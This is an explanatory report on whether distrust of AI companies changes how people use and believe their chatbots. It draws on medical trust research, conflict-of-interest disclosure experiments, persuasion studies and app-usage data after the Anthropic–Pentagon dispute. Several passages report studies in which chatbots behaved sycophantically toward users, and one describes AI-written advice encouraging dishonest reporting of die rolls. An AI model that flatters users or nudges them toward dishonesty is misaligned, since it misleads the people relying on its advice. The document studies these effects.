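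Citations let users check a chatbot's answers, but they can also make answers seem trustworthy to users who don't check. In an experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people rated a chatbot's answers as more trustworthy when they came with citations. They rated answers with random citations lower than answers with accurate ones, so at least some people noticed what the citations contained. Those who checked the citations by hovering over them tended to trust the answers less. Checking may have revealed weak sources, or people who already had doubts may have checked more.

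The company's motives matter most for some of the answers that users are least able to check, such as a recommendation of accounting software that might earn the company a commission. The translator's experience with formulas and train times is a poor guide to whether she should trust such a recommendation. What she has read about the company is more relevant, but if she thinks the chatbot is right nine times out of ten, she may assume its software recommendation is just as reliable.

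## What medicine shows about following advice from distrusted institutions

Patients are often in the same position as the translator with her software recommendation. A man whose doctor prescribes a drug for high blood pressure can't tell whether a cheaper one would work as well, and he knows its manufacturer wants to sell more of it. He may distrust both the manufacturer and his health insurer and still take the pill every morning because his doctor told him to. Medical researchers have studied this split for decades, usually with longer questionnaires than pollsters use to ask about AI.

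### Trust in one's own doctor and in doctors generally

*Trust in Physicians and Medical Institutions* (Hall, Dugan and colleagues, 2001) reviewed the research on trust in medicine and proposed a formal definition. *Development of abbreviated measures to assess patient trust in a physician* (Dugan, Trachtenberg and Hall, 2005) defined patient trust as the "optimistic acceptance of a vulnerable situation" by someone who believes the provider will look after her interests. The provider can be a doctor, a hospital, an insurer or the whole medical system, so a patient can trust each to a different degree.

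Patients judge medicine as a whole and their own doctors on different evidence. In *Changing Medical Organization and the Erosion of Trust*, Mechanic (1996) writes that media and current events shape trust in medicine as a whole, while trust in a particular doctor depends on whether the patient finds that doctor competent, responsible and caring. Chatbot users seem to separate their evidence about firms and chatbots in much the same way.

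Hall, Camacho and colleagues (2002), in *Trust in the Medical Profession*, telephoned 502 American adults who had a regular doctor. Respondents rated 11 statements about doctors, such as "All in all, you trust doctors completely", for a total score between 11 and 55. The average was 33.5 for doctors in general and 42.7 when the researchers reworded the statements to refer to each person's own doctor. That is roughly the difference between answering "neutral" and "agree" on each statement.

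Patients' trust in doctors generally and their trust in their own doctor had a correlation of only 0.31. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, about 40% of the people with below-average trust in doctors generally would have above-average trust in their own, compared with 50% if the two attitudes were unrelated. A patient's opinion of the profession is therefore a weak predictor of her opinion of her own doctor.

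Dugan, Trachtenberg and Hall shortened the questionnaires to five statements each and included one about the respondent's health insurer.

| Whom patients judged | One of the five statements (paraphrased) | Average score, from 5 to 25 | Correlation with trust in own doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own doctor | This doctor is extremely thorough and careful | 20.4 | |
| Doctors in general | A doctor would never mislead you | 15.0 | 0.31 |
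| Own insurer | The insurer would give you a straight answer | 16.6 | 0.28 |

Insurers scored higher than doctors in general, which is surprising because a poll cited by Blendon and Benson (2022), in *Trust in Medicine, the Health System & Public Health*, found that 84% of Americans trusted doctors completely or somewhat and only 33% trusted health insurance companies. The wording of the statements probably explains the reversal. Few people would agree that any professional never misleads anyone, but a straight answer is a modest expectation. Respondents also rated their own insurer rather than the industry. The Global Dialogues questions about chatbots and AI companies differ in wording too, and the medical scales show that such differences can change which of two parties scores higher.

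Hall and colleagues found that respondents who trusted doctors' skill also tended to trust their honesty and their concern for patients, so the answers seemed to reflect one general attitude. Worry that doctors might pass on embarrassing information was only weakly related to the other answers, and most respondents didn't have it. Chatbot users worry much more about their data. If that worry is just as separate from their other opinions, this would help explain why it has so little effect on what they think of chatbots' answers.

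Low trust in the profession still matters to patients' behaviour. In Hall and colleagues' survey, people who trusted doctors generally were more likely to say that they always follow doctors' recommendations (a correlation of 0.46). *How patients' trust relates to their involvement in medical care* found that trust in the profession was associated with all five attitudes to care that it examined, including readiness to seek professional help and to let the doctor make decisions, while trust in one's own doctor was associated only with always following recommendations. Similarly, people's opinion of AI companies might affect whether they consult a chatbot about their health at all, even if it has little effect on what they do with the answer. These correlations don't establish which came first, though, since a good experience with treatment could improve a patient's opinion of doctors in general.

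### Satisfied patients in a distrusted system

In 2014 Blendon, Benson and Hero described a similar split in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using a 2011–2013 survey of 29 industrialised countries. Live Science's *Americans' Trust in Doctors Is Falling* reports that 58% of Americans agreed that doctors in their country can be trusted, compared with 83% of people in Switzerland and 79% in Denmark. The United States tied for 24th place on trust but ranked third for patients' satisfaction with their treatment at their last doctor's visit. No other country in the survey combined such low trust with such high satisfaction.

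PNHP's *Improving trust in the profession*, a commentary from a group of doctors who campaign for public health insurance, quotes at length an article by Blendon and his co-authors. They doubt that the lack of universal coverage is the main cause of low trust in the profession, because countries at both ends of the trust ranking have many kinds of health system. They put more weight on cost, because Americans see high prices as the biggest problem in health care and don't see doctors' organisations trying to solve it. A patient could therefore be pleased with her own doctor and still think that doctors as a lobby look after their own interests.

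Part of the split arises because satisfaction is a judgment of a past visit, whereas trust is an expectation about what will happen next. A patient can be satisfied because the doctor was friendly and the rash went away, without having any view on whether the doctor would admit a mistake. The 58% is also a majority, and is low only compared with other countries.

Surveys that ask about both people's own healthcare providers and health institutions still find a large difference in trust. In August 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 87% of 1,904 US adults were confident that their own doctor, nurse or other main provider gives them trustworthy information about public health. Medical Economics (2026) reports that between 59% and 61% had confidence in each of three federal health agencies. Confidence in the agencies had fallen sharply, but confidence in people's own providers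 had hardly changed from 88% in September 2024. Trust in health institutions can evidently fall a long way without reducing people's trust in the clinicians who treat them.

Americans appear to trust medical AI about as little as they trust institutions, and less than they trust their own doctors. United States of Care's *People's Health Care Survey* (2026) found that most of the 2,732 registered voters it reached trusted their own primary care provider, while about one in ten fully trusted AI health tools. Similarly few fully trusted insurers, drug companies or elected officials. Full trust is a strict standard, and some respondents may never have used an AI health tool, but people in the Global Dialogues also trusted family doctors more than chatbots.

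### Taking the drug and distrusting the company

Prescription drugs are a closer match for chatbots than doctors are, because the distrusted company makes the product. In the poll that Blendon and Benson cite, only 34% of Americans trusted pharmaceutical companies, and 3% trusted them completely. KFF's *Public Opinion on Prescription Drugs and Their Prices* (2026) reports that 66% of adults take at least one prescription drug and 31% take four or more.

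KFF did not report how many people who take these drugs distrust the companies, but the two polls together set a rough minimum. If 66% take a drug and 66% don't trust the companies, at least 32% must do both, which is about half of those who take one. The polls are several years apart, and some of the people counted as not trusting the companies may have no opinion of them. Even so, it must be very common for people to take medicine from companies they don't trust.

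Most people complain about drug companies' prices rather than whether their drugs work. In KFF's poll, 82% called the prices unreasonable, while 63% said that drugs developed in the past 20 years have made Americans' lives better. More than three-quarters of Democrats, Republicans and independents alike named company profits as a major cause of the prices. Someone can therefore think a company is greedy and still believe its pills are effective. Price can also stop people from using a drug they think works. In the past year, 43% of adults had at least once not taken a medicine as prescribed because of its cost.

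Vaccines narrow the gap between distrusting an institution and refusing what it offers. Among people polled who were unwilling or unsure about getting a coronavirus vaccine, 37% cited distrust of the government as a reason and 28% cited distrust of the scientists and companies that make it. A larger share, 58%, thought the vaccine was too untested. Someone taking medication for high blood pressure can watch their readings fall, but a healthy person offered a new vaccine has no experience of it and no symptoms for it to relieve, so they have little to go on besides the reputation of the people behind it.

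### When an adviser discloses a conflict of interest

All of this evidence concerns people who distrust an institution in the background. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments on people who distrust the adviser in front of them. The experiments involved 585 pairs of strangers, with one person in each pair advising and the other choosing.

In the first experiment, the adviser sat in a truck parked in Pittsburgh and compared two lotteries that awarded prizes on the roll of a die. Lottery A was clearly better, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. The adviser wrote a recommendation on a form that also listed the prizes, then handed it to the chooser and watched her decide. Some advisers earned a prize whatever she picked, and the rest earned one only if she picked lottery B. Of those who needed her to pick B, some had to write on the form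 that they would benefit if she did, and the others had to keep quiet about it.

Advisers with no conflict of interest recommended A 93% of the time, and 93% of their choosers took it. Most advisers with a conflict recommended B, the worse option. Of the choosers who received this bad advice, 53% followed it when the adviser did not disclose the conflict, and 81% followed it when the adviser did. Yet disclosure lowered trust in the advice. Choosers who were told of the conflict agreed less strongly that the adviser had put their interests first, with an average of 2.86 out of 5 instead of 3.35, and were less pleased with their choice.

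The other experiments varied the size of the prizes, who disclosed the conflict and whether the adviser was watching. The percentages below are the shares of choosers who took the worse lottery after their adviser recommended it.

| Experiment | No disclosure | Adviser discloses | Researchers disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original design | 53% | 81% | |
| 2. Larger prizes | 36% | 82% | |
| 3. Disclosure from outside | | 84% | 52% |
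| 4. Whether the adviser knows of the disclosure | | 92% | 72% if the adviser knows, 47% if not |
| 5. Choice made in private | 15% | 59% | |
| 5. Choice made in front of the adviser, then a private second chance | 28%, then 28% | 88%, then 50% | |
| 6. Adviser knows about a hidden prize | 64% | 87% | |

Raising the top prize to $50 made people more careful when they knew of no conflict of interest, but it didn't protect them from the effect of disclosure. In the sixth experiment, each lottery included a mystery gift that only the adviser knew about, which gave choosers some reason to defer to the adviser. Disclosure lowered their trust from 3.43 to 2.47 but still raised compliance.

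Sah and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call the panhandler effect. Once a chooser knows that the adviser gains if she picks lottery B, the recommendation becomes a request for a favour, which she finds hard to refuse in person. In the first experiment, choosers who had read a disclosure said they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more uncomfortable about turning the advice down. They answered these questions after choosing, so some may have been making sense of a choice they already regretted.

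The experiments that changed the situation are better evidence, because they kept the adviser's gain the same. When the researchers, rather than the adviser, told choosers about the conflict of interest privately, compliance fell from 84% to 52%, although trust was about as low in both cases. If choosers were only being kind, it shouldn't have mattered who told them. Compliance fell furthest when choosers knew that the adviser was unaware of the disclosure, since they could then refuse the advice without seeming to refuse a favour.

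*Insinuation Anxiety*, a later paper by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, describes another source of pressure. A patient who learns that her doctor profits from a treatment may accept it to avoid giving offence, since refusing could seem to imply that the doctor is corrupt. This anxiety appeared whether the conflict of interest was large or small, and whether the adviser disclosed it voluntarily or because the law required it. As with the panhandler effect, it was weaker when somebody else made the disclosure.

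Disclosing a conflict had a weaker effect when people could choose in private or change their minds later, but the effect did not fully disappear. Of the choosers who took the worse lottery in front of an adviser who had disclosed a conflict, 43% changed their minds once the adviser had left. After these changes, 50% of those who had heard a disclosure still chose the worse lottery, compared with 28% of those who had heard none. This difference was no longer statistically significant, but the comparison included only 49 people. Among people who decided in private from the start, disclosure raised compliance from 15% to 59%. Their privacy was incomplete, however, because advisers could later work out the choice from whether they received a $5 voucher.

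Real patients may react less strongly. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* describes a 2019 study in which Rose and colleagues told patients about their doctors' financial ties to industry. The patients became more aware of the ties, but they trusted their doctors as much as before and were just as likely to keep their appointments. They were ill and had presumably chosen their doctors, while Sah's choosers had known their advisers for only a few minutes. The patients also learned about payments in general, whereas a chooser in the truck knew that the adviser would gain from the specific decision being made.

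### Contact, dependence and safeguards

Patients trust their own doctors much more than doctors in general. Hall and colleagues suggest that personal contact itself raises trust, since people tend to trust individuals more than systems. Patients may also need to believe that their doctor is better than average, because the alternative is frightening when they are ill. The researchers found little sign that respondents were just giving polite answers.

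Patients also leave doctors they don't trust. Almost half of the respondents, 239 out of 496, had changed doctors because they were dissatisfied, so many of the doctors in the survey were ones patients had chosen to keep. The survey also left out anyone who had not seen a regular doctor at least twice in two years, which would exclude many people who avoid doctors. Chatbot users can likewise switch to another chatbot or give up when they get poor answers, so those who remain will think well of whatever they still use.

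If contact matters, patients' opinions of their own doctor should differ more from their opinions of the profession as they get to know the doctor. Hall and colleagues tested this by comparing people who had made up to 10 visits with people who had made more. The result went in the expected direction but was not statistically significant. The study could easily have missed a real effect, because it divided patients into only two groups and included none who had just met their doctor.

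Dependence might also raise trust, because a sick person has to rely on someone and may feel better if she trusts them. Shenolikar, Balkrishnan and Hall (2004), in *How patient-physician encounters in critical medical situations affect trust*, looked for this effect in a survey of 1,117 Americans. People whose doctor had evaluated them for a condition they thought serious did trust that doctor more, but the correlation was only 0.08. Those prescribed a drug they thought could have serious side effects trusted their doctor slightly less. Illness therefore seems to explain very little of the difference in trust. It explains reliance much better, since a man with a broken hip goes to the hospital whatever he thinks of hospitals. He is a reluctant user, like the bank customer who needs his card unblocked.

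A different explanation is that safeguards let patients rely on medical advice without trusting anyone's motives. A negligent doctor can lose her licence or face a lawsuit. A drug company must persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, to approve a drug before selling it, and the agency keeps monitoring the drug for harmful effects afterwards. Like the customers in Baier's shop who count on the security guards, a patient can expect the company to behave because misbehaviour would be expensive.

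It is hard to tell how much of patients' reliance comes from these safeguards. Blendon and Benson report that only half of Americans trusted medical advice from the FDA at least somewhat in October 2021. KFF's *Health Information and Trust Polling Dashboard* (2026) again finds that about half trust the FDA or the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for health information. Many people who take prescription drugs must therefore have doubts about both the maker and the regulator. They may count on the doctor to choose well. Or they may rarely think about safeguards, but because the worst drugs never reach the pharmacy, the pills they take usually help and they keep taking them.

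### How far the comparison holds for chatbots

A doctor can take the patient's side against an institution. When Hall and colleagues asked whether doctors will fight hard to get health insurers to pay for treatment, the average answer was 3.47 out of 5, one of the highest among the 25 statements they tested. So a patient who distrusts her insurer has a reason to trust her doctor more, because the doctor is an ally who knows how the insurer works. A chatbot lacks this independence. It can criticise its maker in an answer, but the company controls its training and can withdraw it, and the chatbot has no career or conscience of its own to weigh against an instruction.

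This makes the chatbot more like the pill than like the doctor who prescribes it. But a pill's contents stay the same from month to month, while a company can change its chatbot at any time. A patient also usually gets the pill from a doctor who has examined her and who earns the same whichever brand she takes, whereas a user gets advice directly from the chatbot. Chatbots hold no medical licence, and certification of AI systems is a matter for future policy. A user who relies on a chatbot as confidently as on her medicine may be assuming protections that don't exist.

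Chatbots can provide something closer to a doctor's personal contact than one might expect. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, the language models were more engaged than the human advisers, offering more facts and more often giving an opinion with reasons. Participants found them more rational and convincing, but also more sycophantic. A user who gets this much attention at any hour could feel looked after much as a patient does, even though no one in the conversation has a duty to her.

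The social pressure in Sah's experiments is the part least likely to carry over to chatbots. The panhandler effect requires an adviser who will lose something if the chooser refuses, and insinuation anxiety requires one who could take offence. A chatbot earns no commission, and the user is usually alone. Reeves and Nass found that people were polite to a computer when they rated it on the same machine, so users may feel a little awkward about rejecting a chatbot's advice. But people gave up nothing by being polite in a questionnaire, whereas choosers in the truck gave up a chance of a $20 voucher. If social pressure made disclosure backfire, telling users that the company profits from a recommendation should make them less likely to follow it.

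Researchers have tested disclosure with AI advisers, but in situations that differ from Sah's. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), participants could profit by lying about the roll of a die. After reading AI-written advice that encouraged dishonesty, 32% reported a six, compared with 21% of those who got no advice. Telling participants that an AI had written the advice made no difference (the average report was 4.61 when they knew and 4.59 when they didn't). However, the advice gave people an excuse to do something that paid them, so they had no reason to resist it. They also learned only that the adviser was an AI, not who would gain from the advice. *Ads that Talk Back*, in which sponsored content made some users distrust the chatbot, came closer to a real conflict of interest.

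Disclosure can also backfire without social pressure. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) found that disclosing a conflict of interest could make bloggers more persuasive, because readers took the disclosure as a sign of expertise. The effect weakened when readers thought about what the disclosure meant. Loewenstein, Sah and Cain warn that patients may likewise conclude from a drug company's payments that their doctor must be an expert on its drugs. If the translator's chatbot mentioned its maker's partnership with an accounting software company, she might discount the recommendation or suppose that the chatbot knows that software especially well.

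## When distrust of a company changes use, and when it does not

Suppose the translator reads that the firm behind her chatbot does earn a commission on accounting software. She could carry on as before, take her software questions elsewhere, switch to a rival chatbot or give up chatbots. Researchers have two accounts of what people in her position do. In one, they keep using the product because they feel they have no real choice. In the other, their distrust of the company spreads to the product, so they use it less or believe it less.

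### Digital resignation

The communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow set out the first account in *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019), which describes people as digitally resigned when they want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. In an earlier survey of Americans by Turow, Draper and Michael Hennessy, 58% agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and that they had come to accept having little. Draper and Turow argue that companies encourage this feeling, for instance by writing privacy policies that few people can follow.

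Resigned and contented users look alike from outside, since both click "agree" and carry on. A resigned user would switch if a better option appeared and she believed it really was better, while a contented user would have little reason to.

Many chatbot users may be resigned to weaker data security. In the Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 71% of Americans expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 49% used chatbots. At least 20% of adults, or about four in ten chatbot users, must therefore do both. But people can expect their data to become less secure without minding much, or without feeling powerless, and the question covered neither.

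### The privacy paradox

Resignation is one explanation of the privacy paradox, the finding that people say they care about privacy but give away personal data for convenience or small rewards. In a 2001 experiment by Sarah Spiekermann and colleagues, online shoppers answered most of a sales program's personal questions, even if they had earlier expressed strong concern about privacy.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021) that people can value privacy and still share personal data without contradicting themselves, because their survey answers concern privacy in general while their behaviour concerns one risk in one setting. A translator who types her rent into a chatbot has decided only that this figure is safe enough to share. The same reasoning applies to distrust of companies, since someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe may still sincerely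 distrust its maker.

Other critics question how common the paradox is. Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar (2017) combined 166 studies and found that people with more privacy concerns used online services somewhat less, shared less information and did more to protect themselves. But concerned people used social networks about as much as anyone else, probably because leaving one means leaving friends behind. Chatbot users have no friends on the service, so they should find it easier to leave unless something else keeps them there.

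### What makes chatbots hard to give up

People who distrust a chatbot company probably keep using its product mainly because it saves them time. In Pew's survey, 61% of chatbot users said that chatbots help their productivity, and 58% said that chatbots help keep them informed. A user who quit would lose these benefits at once, but her gain in privacy would be less certain because the company already has her old conversations.

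Those conversations also make the chatbot more useful to the translator. If it has stored her clients' names and the way she likes her invoices, she would have to explain all this again to a rival chatbot. Companies that want to attract each other's users can make switching easier. In March 2026 Anthropic made Claude's memory free and made it easier to import memories saved elsewhere, according to *Anthropic's Pentagon Contract Fallout*, an article on the marketing trade site DesignRush. Easier switching doesn't help people who want to stop using chatbots altogether.

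Some users want only one particular model. *Keep4o* was a campaign by users of GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI planned to retire. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analysed the campaign's posts and found that the most direct demand was for OpenAI to restore or maintain access to the model. Others asked for more control over which model they used, or objected when OpenAI changed how the model behaved. These users were angry with the company because they wanted to keep using its product, so their anger gave them no reason to leave while the model remained available.

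For most purposes, though, rival chatbots are similar. Pew asked about seven brands, and the shares of adults who use each one add up to 116%. Since 49% of adults use chatbots, the average user must use more than two of them. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* also describes people spreading their use across different models and products. Someone who distrusts only OpenAI can therefore switch easily, perhaps to an app already on her phone. But a user who distrusts every AI company gains nothing by switching, and Draper and Turow's account fits this user best.

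Employers can take away workers' choice of whether to use a chatbot and which one to use. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 75% of employees said their employers expected them to use AI at least weekly, and 44% said daily. These figures are probably too high for workers in general because the project's sample was online. In Pew's American survey, only 38% of working adults used chatbots for tasks at work. An employee whose firm has bought one company's chatbot can't easily switch to another, so her use at work isn't evidence of whether she trusts the chatbot or its maker.

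### How distrust could spread to the product

The second account starts from trust transfer, in which a person's trust in one party affects their trust in another that they see as connected to it. Katherine Stewart tested this in *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web* (2003) and found that people could come to trust an unfamiliar online shop because a site they already trusted linked to it, particularly if they thought the two businesses were related.

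Distrust of OpenAI might lower trust in ChatGPT in the same way. However, Stewart's participants knew almost nothing else about the unfamiliar shop, whereas a regular chatbot user has months of her own experience. Distrust also transfers only if she has the company in mind, but many users seem to treat the chatbot itself as the speaker.

In *Why Different Trust Relationships Matter for Information Systems Users*, Söllner, Hoffmann and Leimeister (2016) found that trust in a system and trust in its provider both affected people's use of the system, but by different routes. A user could therefore stop using a chatbot because she finds its answers poor, or because she wants nothing to do with the firm, even if she finds the answers excellent. If the routes are separate, distrust of the company should mainly affect which chatbot she opens, while distrust of the output should mainly affect how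 far she follows its answers.

### Changing the name of the developer

An experimenter can test whether distrust of a company transfers to its chatbot by giving everyone the same chatbot and varying only what they hear about its maker. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst did this with 403 American adults in *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026). Half of the participants read about DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, and half about ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese one. The researchers had invented both companies, and everyone talked to GPT-4o. Participants first rated their agreement with a statement, either that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or that social media makes people stupid. The chatbot then argued against their view for three rounds.

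Before the conversation, participants rated their trust in the model. Those who read that it was Chinese rated its benevolence and integrity 0.26 standard deviations lower than the other group did, but rated its competence the same. This is what one would expect if people judge motives by reputation without letting that judgment affect their view of skill.

The label had no detectable effect on persuasion. Participants moved towards the chatbot's position, from an average of 25 to 36 on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who thought the chatbot was Chinese moved about as far as the others and conceded points about as often. Only 10 of the 1,209 messages participants wrote insulted the chatbot or its origin.

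Forgetting the label is unlikely to explain the result, because Liu and colleagues excluded people who couldn't recall the model's name and country afterwards. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences in persuasion of about 0.28 standard deviations or more, and the label had lowered trust by slightly less than that. If persuasion had fallen by half as much as trust, the researchers would probably have missed it. The participants also had no reason to distrust either company beyond its nationality, and changing one's mind about social media differs from acting on advice about a tax return.

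*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes a similar experiment that did find a fall in persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to change their minds. Beforehand, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. A stronger version added information about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party (Donald Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans).

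Without a warning, participants' agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The share of participants who completely abandoned the belief was 34% without a warning and 22% with the stronger one. Participants who read the stronger warning wrote longer messages and argued more. Their willingness to use AI this way again was 0.20 standard deviations lower, though their general trust in chatbots was only 0.10 lower.

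The weaker warning, which left Altman out, reduced the change to 0.93 and so had about four-fifths of the stronger warning's effect. Most of the resistance came from what participants had read about the training data, which gave them a reason to doubt ChatGPT on economics. Altman's photograph, which concerned the company's leadership, added little. This could also explain why Liu's label failed, since knowing that a chatbot is Chinese does not suggest any particular error in its arguments about whether social media makes people stupid.

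Even so, the warning did not make people ignore ChatGPT. Those who had read the stronger version still moved nearly three-quarters as far as those who had read nothing. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found a weaker link between trust and influence. Its 2,610 participants talked to a chatbot that agreed with them too readily. When a label disclosed this tendency, participants' trust in the chatbot's moral character fell by 0.18 standard deviations and their trust in its performance by 0.11. They were also slightly less likely to want to use it again, but the labels had only a limited effect on how far the chatbot influenced them.

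None of these experiments named two real developers and then measured the weight of advice. That would be the most direct test, ideally with some questions where the company has an interest in the answer and some where it doesn't. The existing results suggest that distrust of the company would matter much more on questions where it has an interest.

### DeepSeek and ChatGPT in China

Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, compared real products, but in a survey rather than an experiment. Between February and April 2025, they had 405 adults in mainland China rate both DeepSeek, a chatbot from a Chinese company, and ChatGPT on scales from 1 to 5. All of them had recently used at least one Chinese and one foreign AI product. The researchers distinguished cognitive trust, a judgment of how competent and reliable a system is, from affective trust, which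 is closer to an emotional bond. They also measured institutional trust, by which they meant trust in the government and its AI policies.

| Respondents' trust in government | Cognitive trust in DeepSeek | Cognitive trust in ChatGPT | Affective trust in DeepSeek | Affective trust in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| High | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.25 |
| Whole sample | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.18 |

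DeepSeek's advantage was small for cognitive trust (0.13 standard deviations) and moderate for affective trust (0.38). It came mostly from people who trusted their government, while those with low trust in government rated the two chatbots almost equally. This looks like trust transfer, in which confidence in the Chinese authorities extends to a product they oversee. The effect was again larger on feelings about a chatbot than on judgments of its skill.

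But the chatbots differ in much more than nationality. DeepSeek may simply write better Chinese, and people in mainland China usually have to get around official restrictions to reach ChatGPT, which could lower their opinion of it. The study's measure of affective trust also includes willingness to share personal feelings and ideas, so some of the difference may reflect worry about where the data goes. Huang and colleagues did not measure how much people used either chatbot or followed its answers, so they can't show that distrust of an American company reduced anyone's reliance on ChatGPT.

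Interviews suggest that some people choose which chatbot to ask according to whom they distrust. In Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, a graduate student in her twenties says that she uses DeepSeek because data from ChatGPT might go to the US government. But she uses ChatGPT to complain about her university, because "at least then the Chinese government won't know what I said". Her distrust of both governments changes which chatbot she uses for what but hardly reduces her overall use, so a survey that measured only how often she used AI would not show its effect.

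### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A public controversy can show what users do over weeks with the apps they have chosen, whereas experiments last for minutes. On 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost its contract with the Pentagon after refusing to loosen its safeguards on the military use of Claude. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the next day. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that some people on social media called for users to stop using ChatGPT, and that Claude overtook it as the most downloaded app in the United States. The dispute was about the companies' conduct, not the quality of their chatbots' answers, so it comes close to a test of company distrust alone.

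Kara Lee (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% in one day and one-star reviews by 775%, based on data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Daily users fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but Sunday's total was only 2% below the previous Sunday's, so most of the fall was probably the usual weekend lull. A large percentage rise in uninstalls can also involve few users. If one user in 2,000 normally deletes an app on a given day, a 295% rise means that about one in 500 does.

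Claude's growth lasted longer. The analytics firm Apptopia tracks each brand's share of daily users among the leading chatbot apps in the United States. The figures below combine its brief on March, *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), with its brief on April.

| Share of daily users, 2026 | January | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | 38.7% | 38.1% |
| Gemini | about 25% | about 25% | about 25% |
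| Claude | 1.5% | 10% | 13.1% |

Claude's share was about 4% in February. It more than doubled in the month after the dispute and kept rising in April, so the change lasted at least two months.

It is less clear that the dispute hurt ChatGPT. Its share fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, or about 2 points a month, according to Apptopia data reported by Fortune (2026). From January to April 2026 it fell another 7.2 points, or 2.4 a month. The Pentagon deal can't have caused the earlier decline, and the later one was only slightly faster. Claude had also begun to grow before the dispute. DesignRush's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Pentagon Divide and Its Impact on Agency AI Strategy* mentions several other possible causes, including OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials that mocked that decision, and a donation by OpenAI's president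 to a group supporting Trump.

Few people seem to have stopped using chatbots. The total number of daily users across the apps grew by 5% from February to March, then shrank by 1.5% in April, when it was still 3.8% higher than in February. Many of Claude's new users may not have left their old chatbot. If the total in February was 100, Claude gained 6.5 users in March, going from about 4 to 10.5, while all the other apps together lost 1.5, going from 96 to 94.5. The other 5 users Claude gained were either new to these apps or used Claude as well as another chatbot, in which case Apptopia's totals would presumably count them twice. The number of people who switched is probably larger than 1.5, because the market had been growing for months and the other apps might have gained users in March without the dispute. An exact count would require records that follow the same people from one month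 to the next.

Other data also show that the reaction faded but did not disappear. According to Sensor Tower figures reported by Futurism, uninstalls of ChatGPT were 413% higher in March than a year earlier, and 132% higher in April. Some increase was likely anyway, because more people had the app to delete. Appfigures' *ChatGPT at 3* estimates that worldwide downloads held steady at about 1.8 million a day in both months, and that consumers spent 34% more on ChatGPT in April 2026 than a year before. A mostly American boycott might not show up in these worldwide totals. Later in the year, according to American Bazaar, ChatGPT still had more than 1.1 billion monthly users, compared with 245 million for Claude.

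Even people who felt strongly enough to demonstrate mostly kept using AI. At a San Francisco protest described in Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*, most of those interviewed used AI regularly, some daily. Many had recently switched from ChatGPT to another chatbot, and one woman had moved to Gemini. A retired teacher was one of the few who avoided AI altogether. San Francisco probably has more AI enthusiasts than most cities, so protesters elsewhere might have been more willing to avoid it.

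This is roughly what the resignation explanation predicts. Some users who had put up with a company they disliked left once they saw an alternative that seemed better and let them keep the benefits. They did not have to know and trust the new company. Most Americans still had no opinion of Anthropic in Morning Consult's polling that spring, so many people who moved to Claude may have left a company they distrusted for one they knew little about.

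The response also depended on how much people used AI. Apptopia found that about 68% of the heaviest users remained in that group from each month to the next between December 2025 and April 2026, and almost none quit outright. About half of light users stopped each month. Heavy users have more saved time and stored history to lose, but they may also stay because they like the product or need it for work. These figures cover AI apps in general, so someone who switched from ChatGPT to Claude would still count as a heavy user who stayed.

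The app data can't show whether the people who stayed with ChatGPT believed it less. A user might have kept the app, read about the Pentagon deal and begun to check its answers about defence policy while trusting its recipes as before. Downloads and daily user counts measure which product people choose, and distrust of the company could affect how much they rely on a chatbot's answers more or less than it affects that choice.

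### The people whom distrust keeps away

Distrust may also affect whether people start using chatbots at all. Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans who never use chatbots how much each of five possible reasons mattered.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% |
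| Don't trust chatbots to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

Distrust of the companies was not on the list of reasons for avoiding chatbots. The closest reason was concern about personal information, since the company decides what happens to that information, but someone with this concern might be thinking of hackers or the government instead. About 28% of all adults avoid chatbots and give privacy as a major reason, and about 23% avoid them and give accuracy as a major reason. Many people must have given both reasons.

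These answers may overstate how many people avoid chatbots because of distrust. Respondents could choose as many reasons as they liked, and someone who has never felt the need for a chatbot might still choose privacy as one of them. Roughly three-quarters of people over 65 don't use chatbots, and many of them might not even if they trusted the companies. But two-thirds of non-users said they were not too likely or not at all likely to use a chatbot in the next year.

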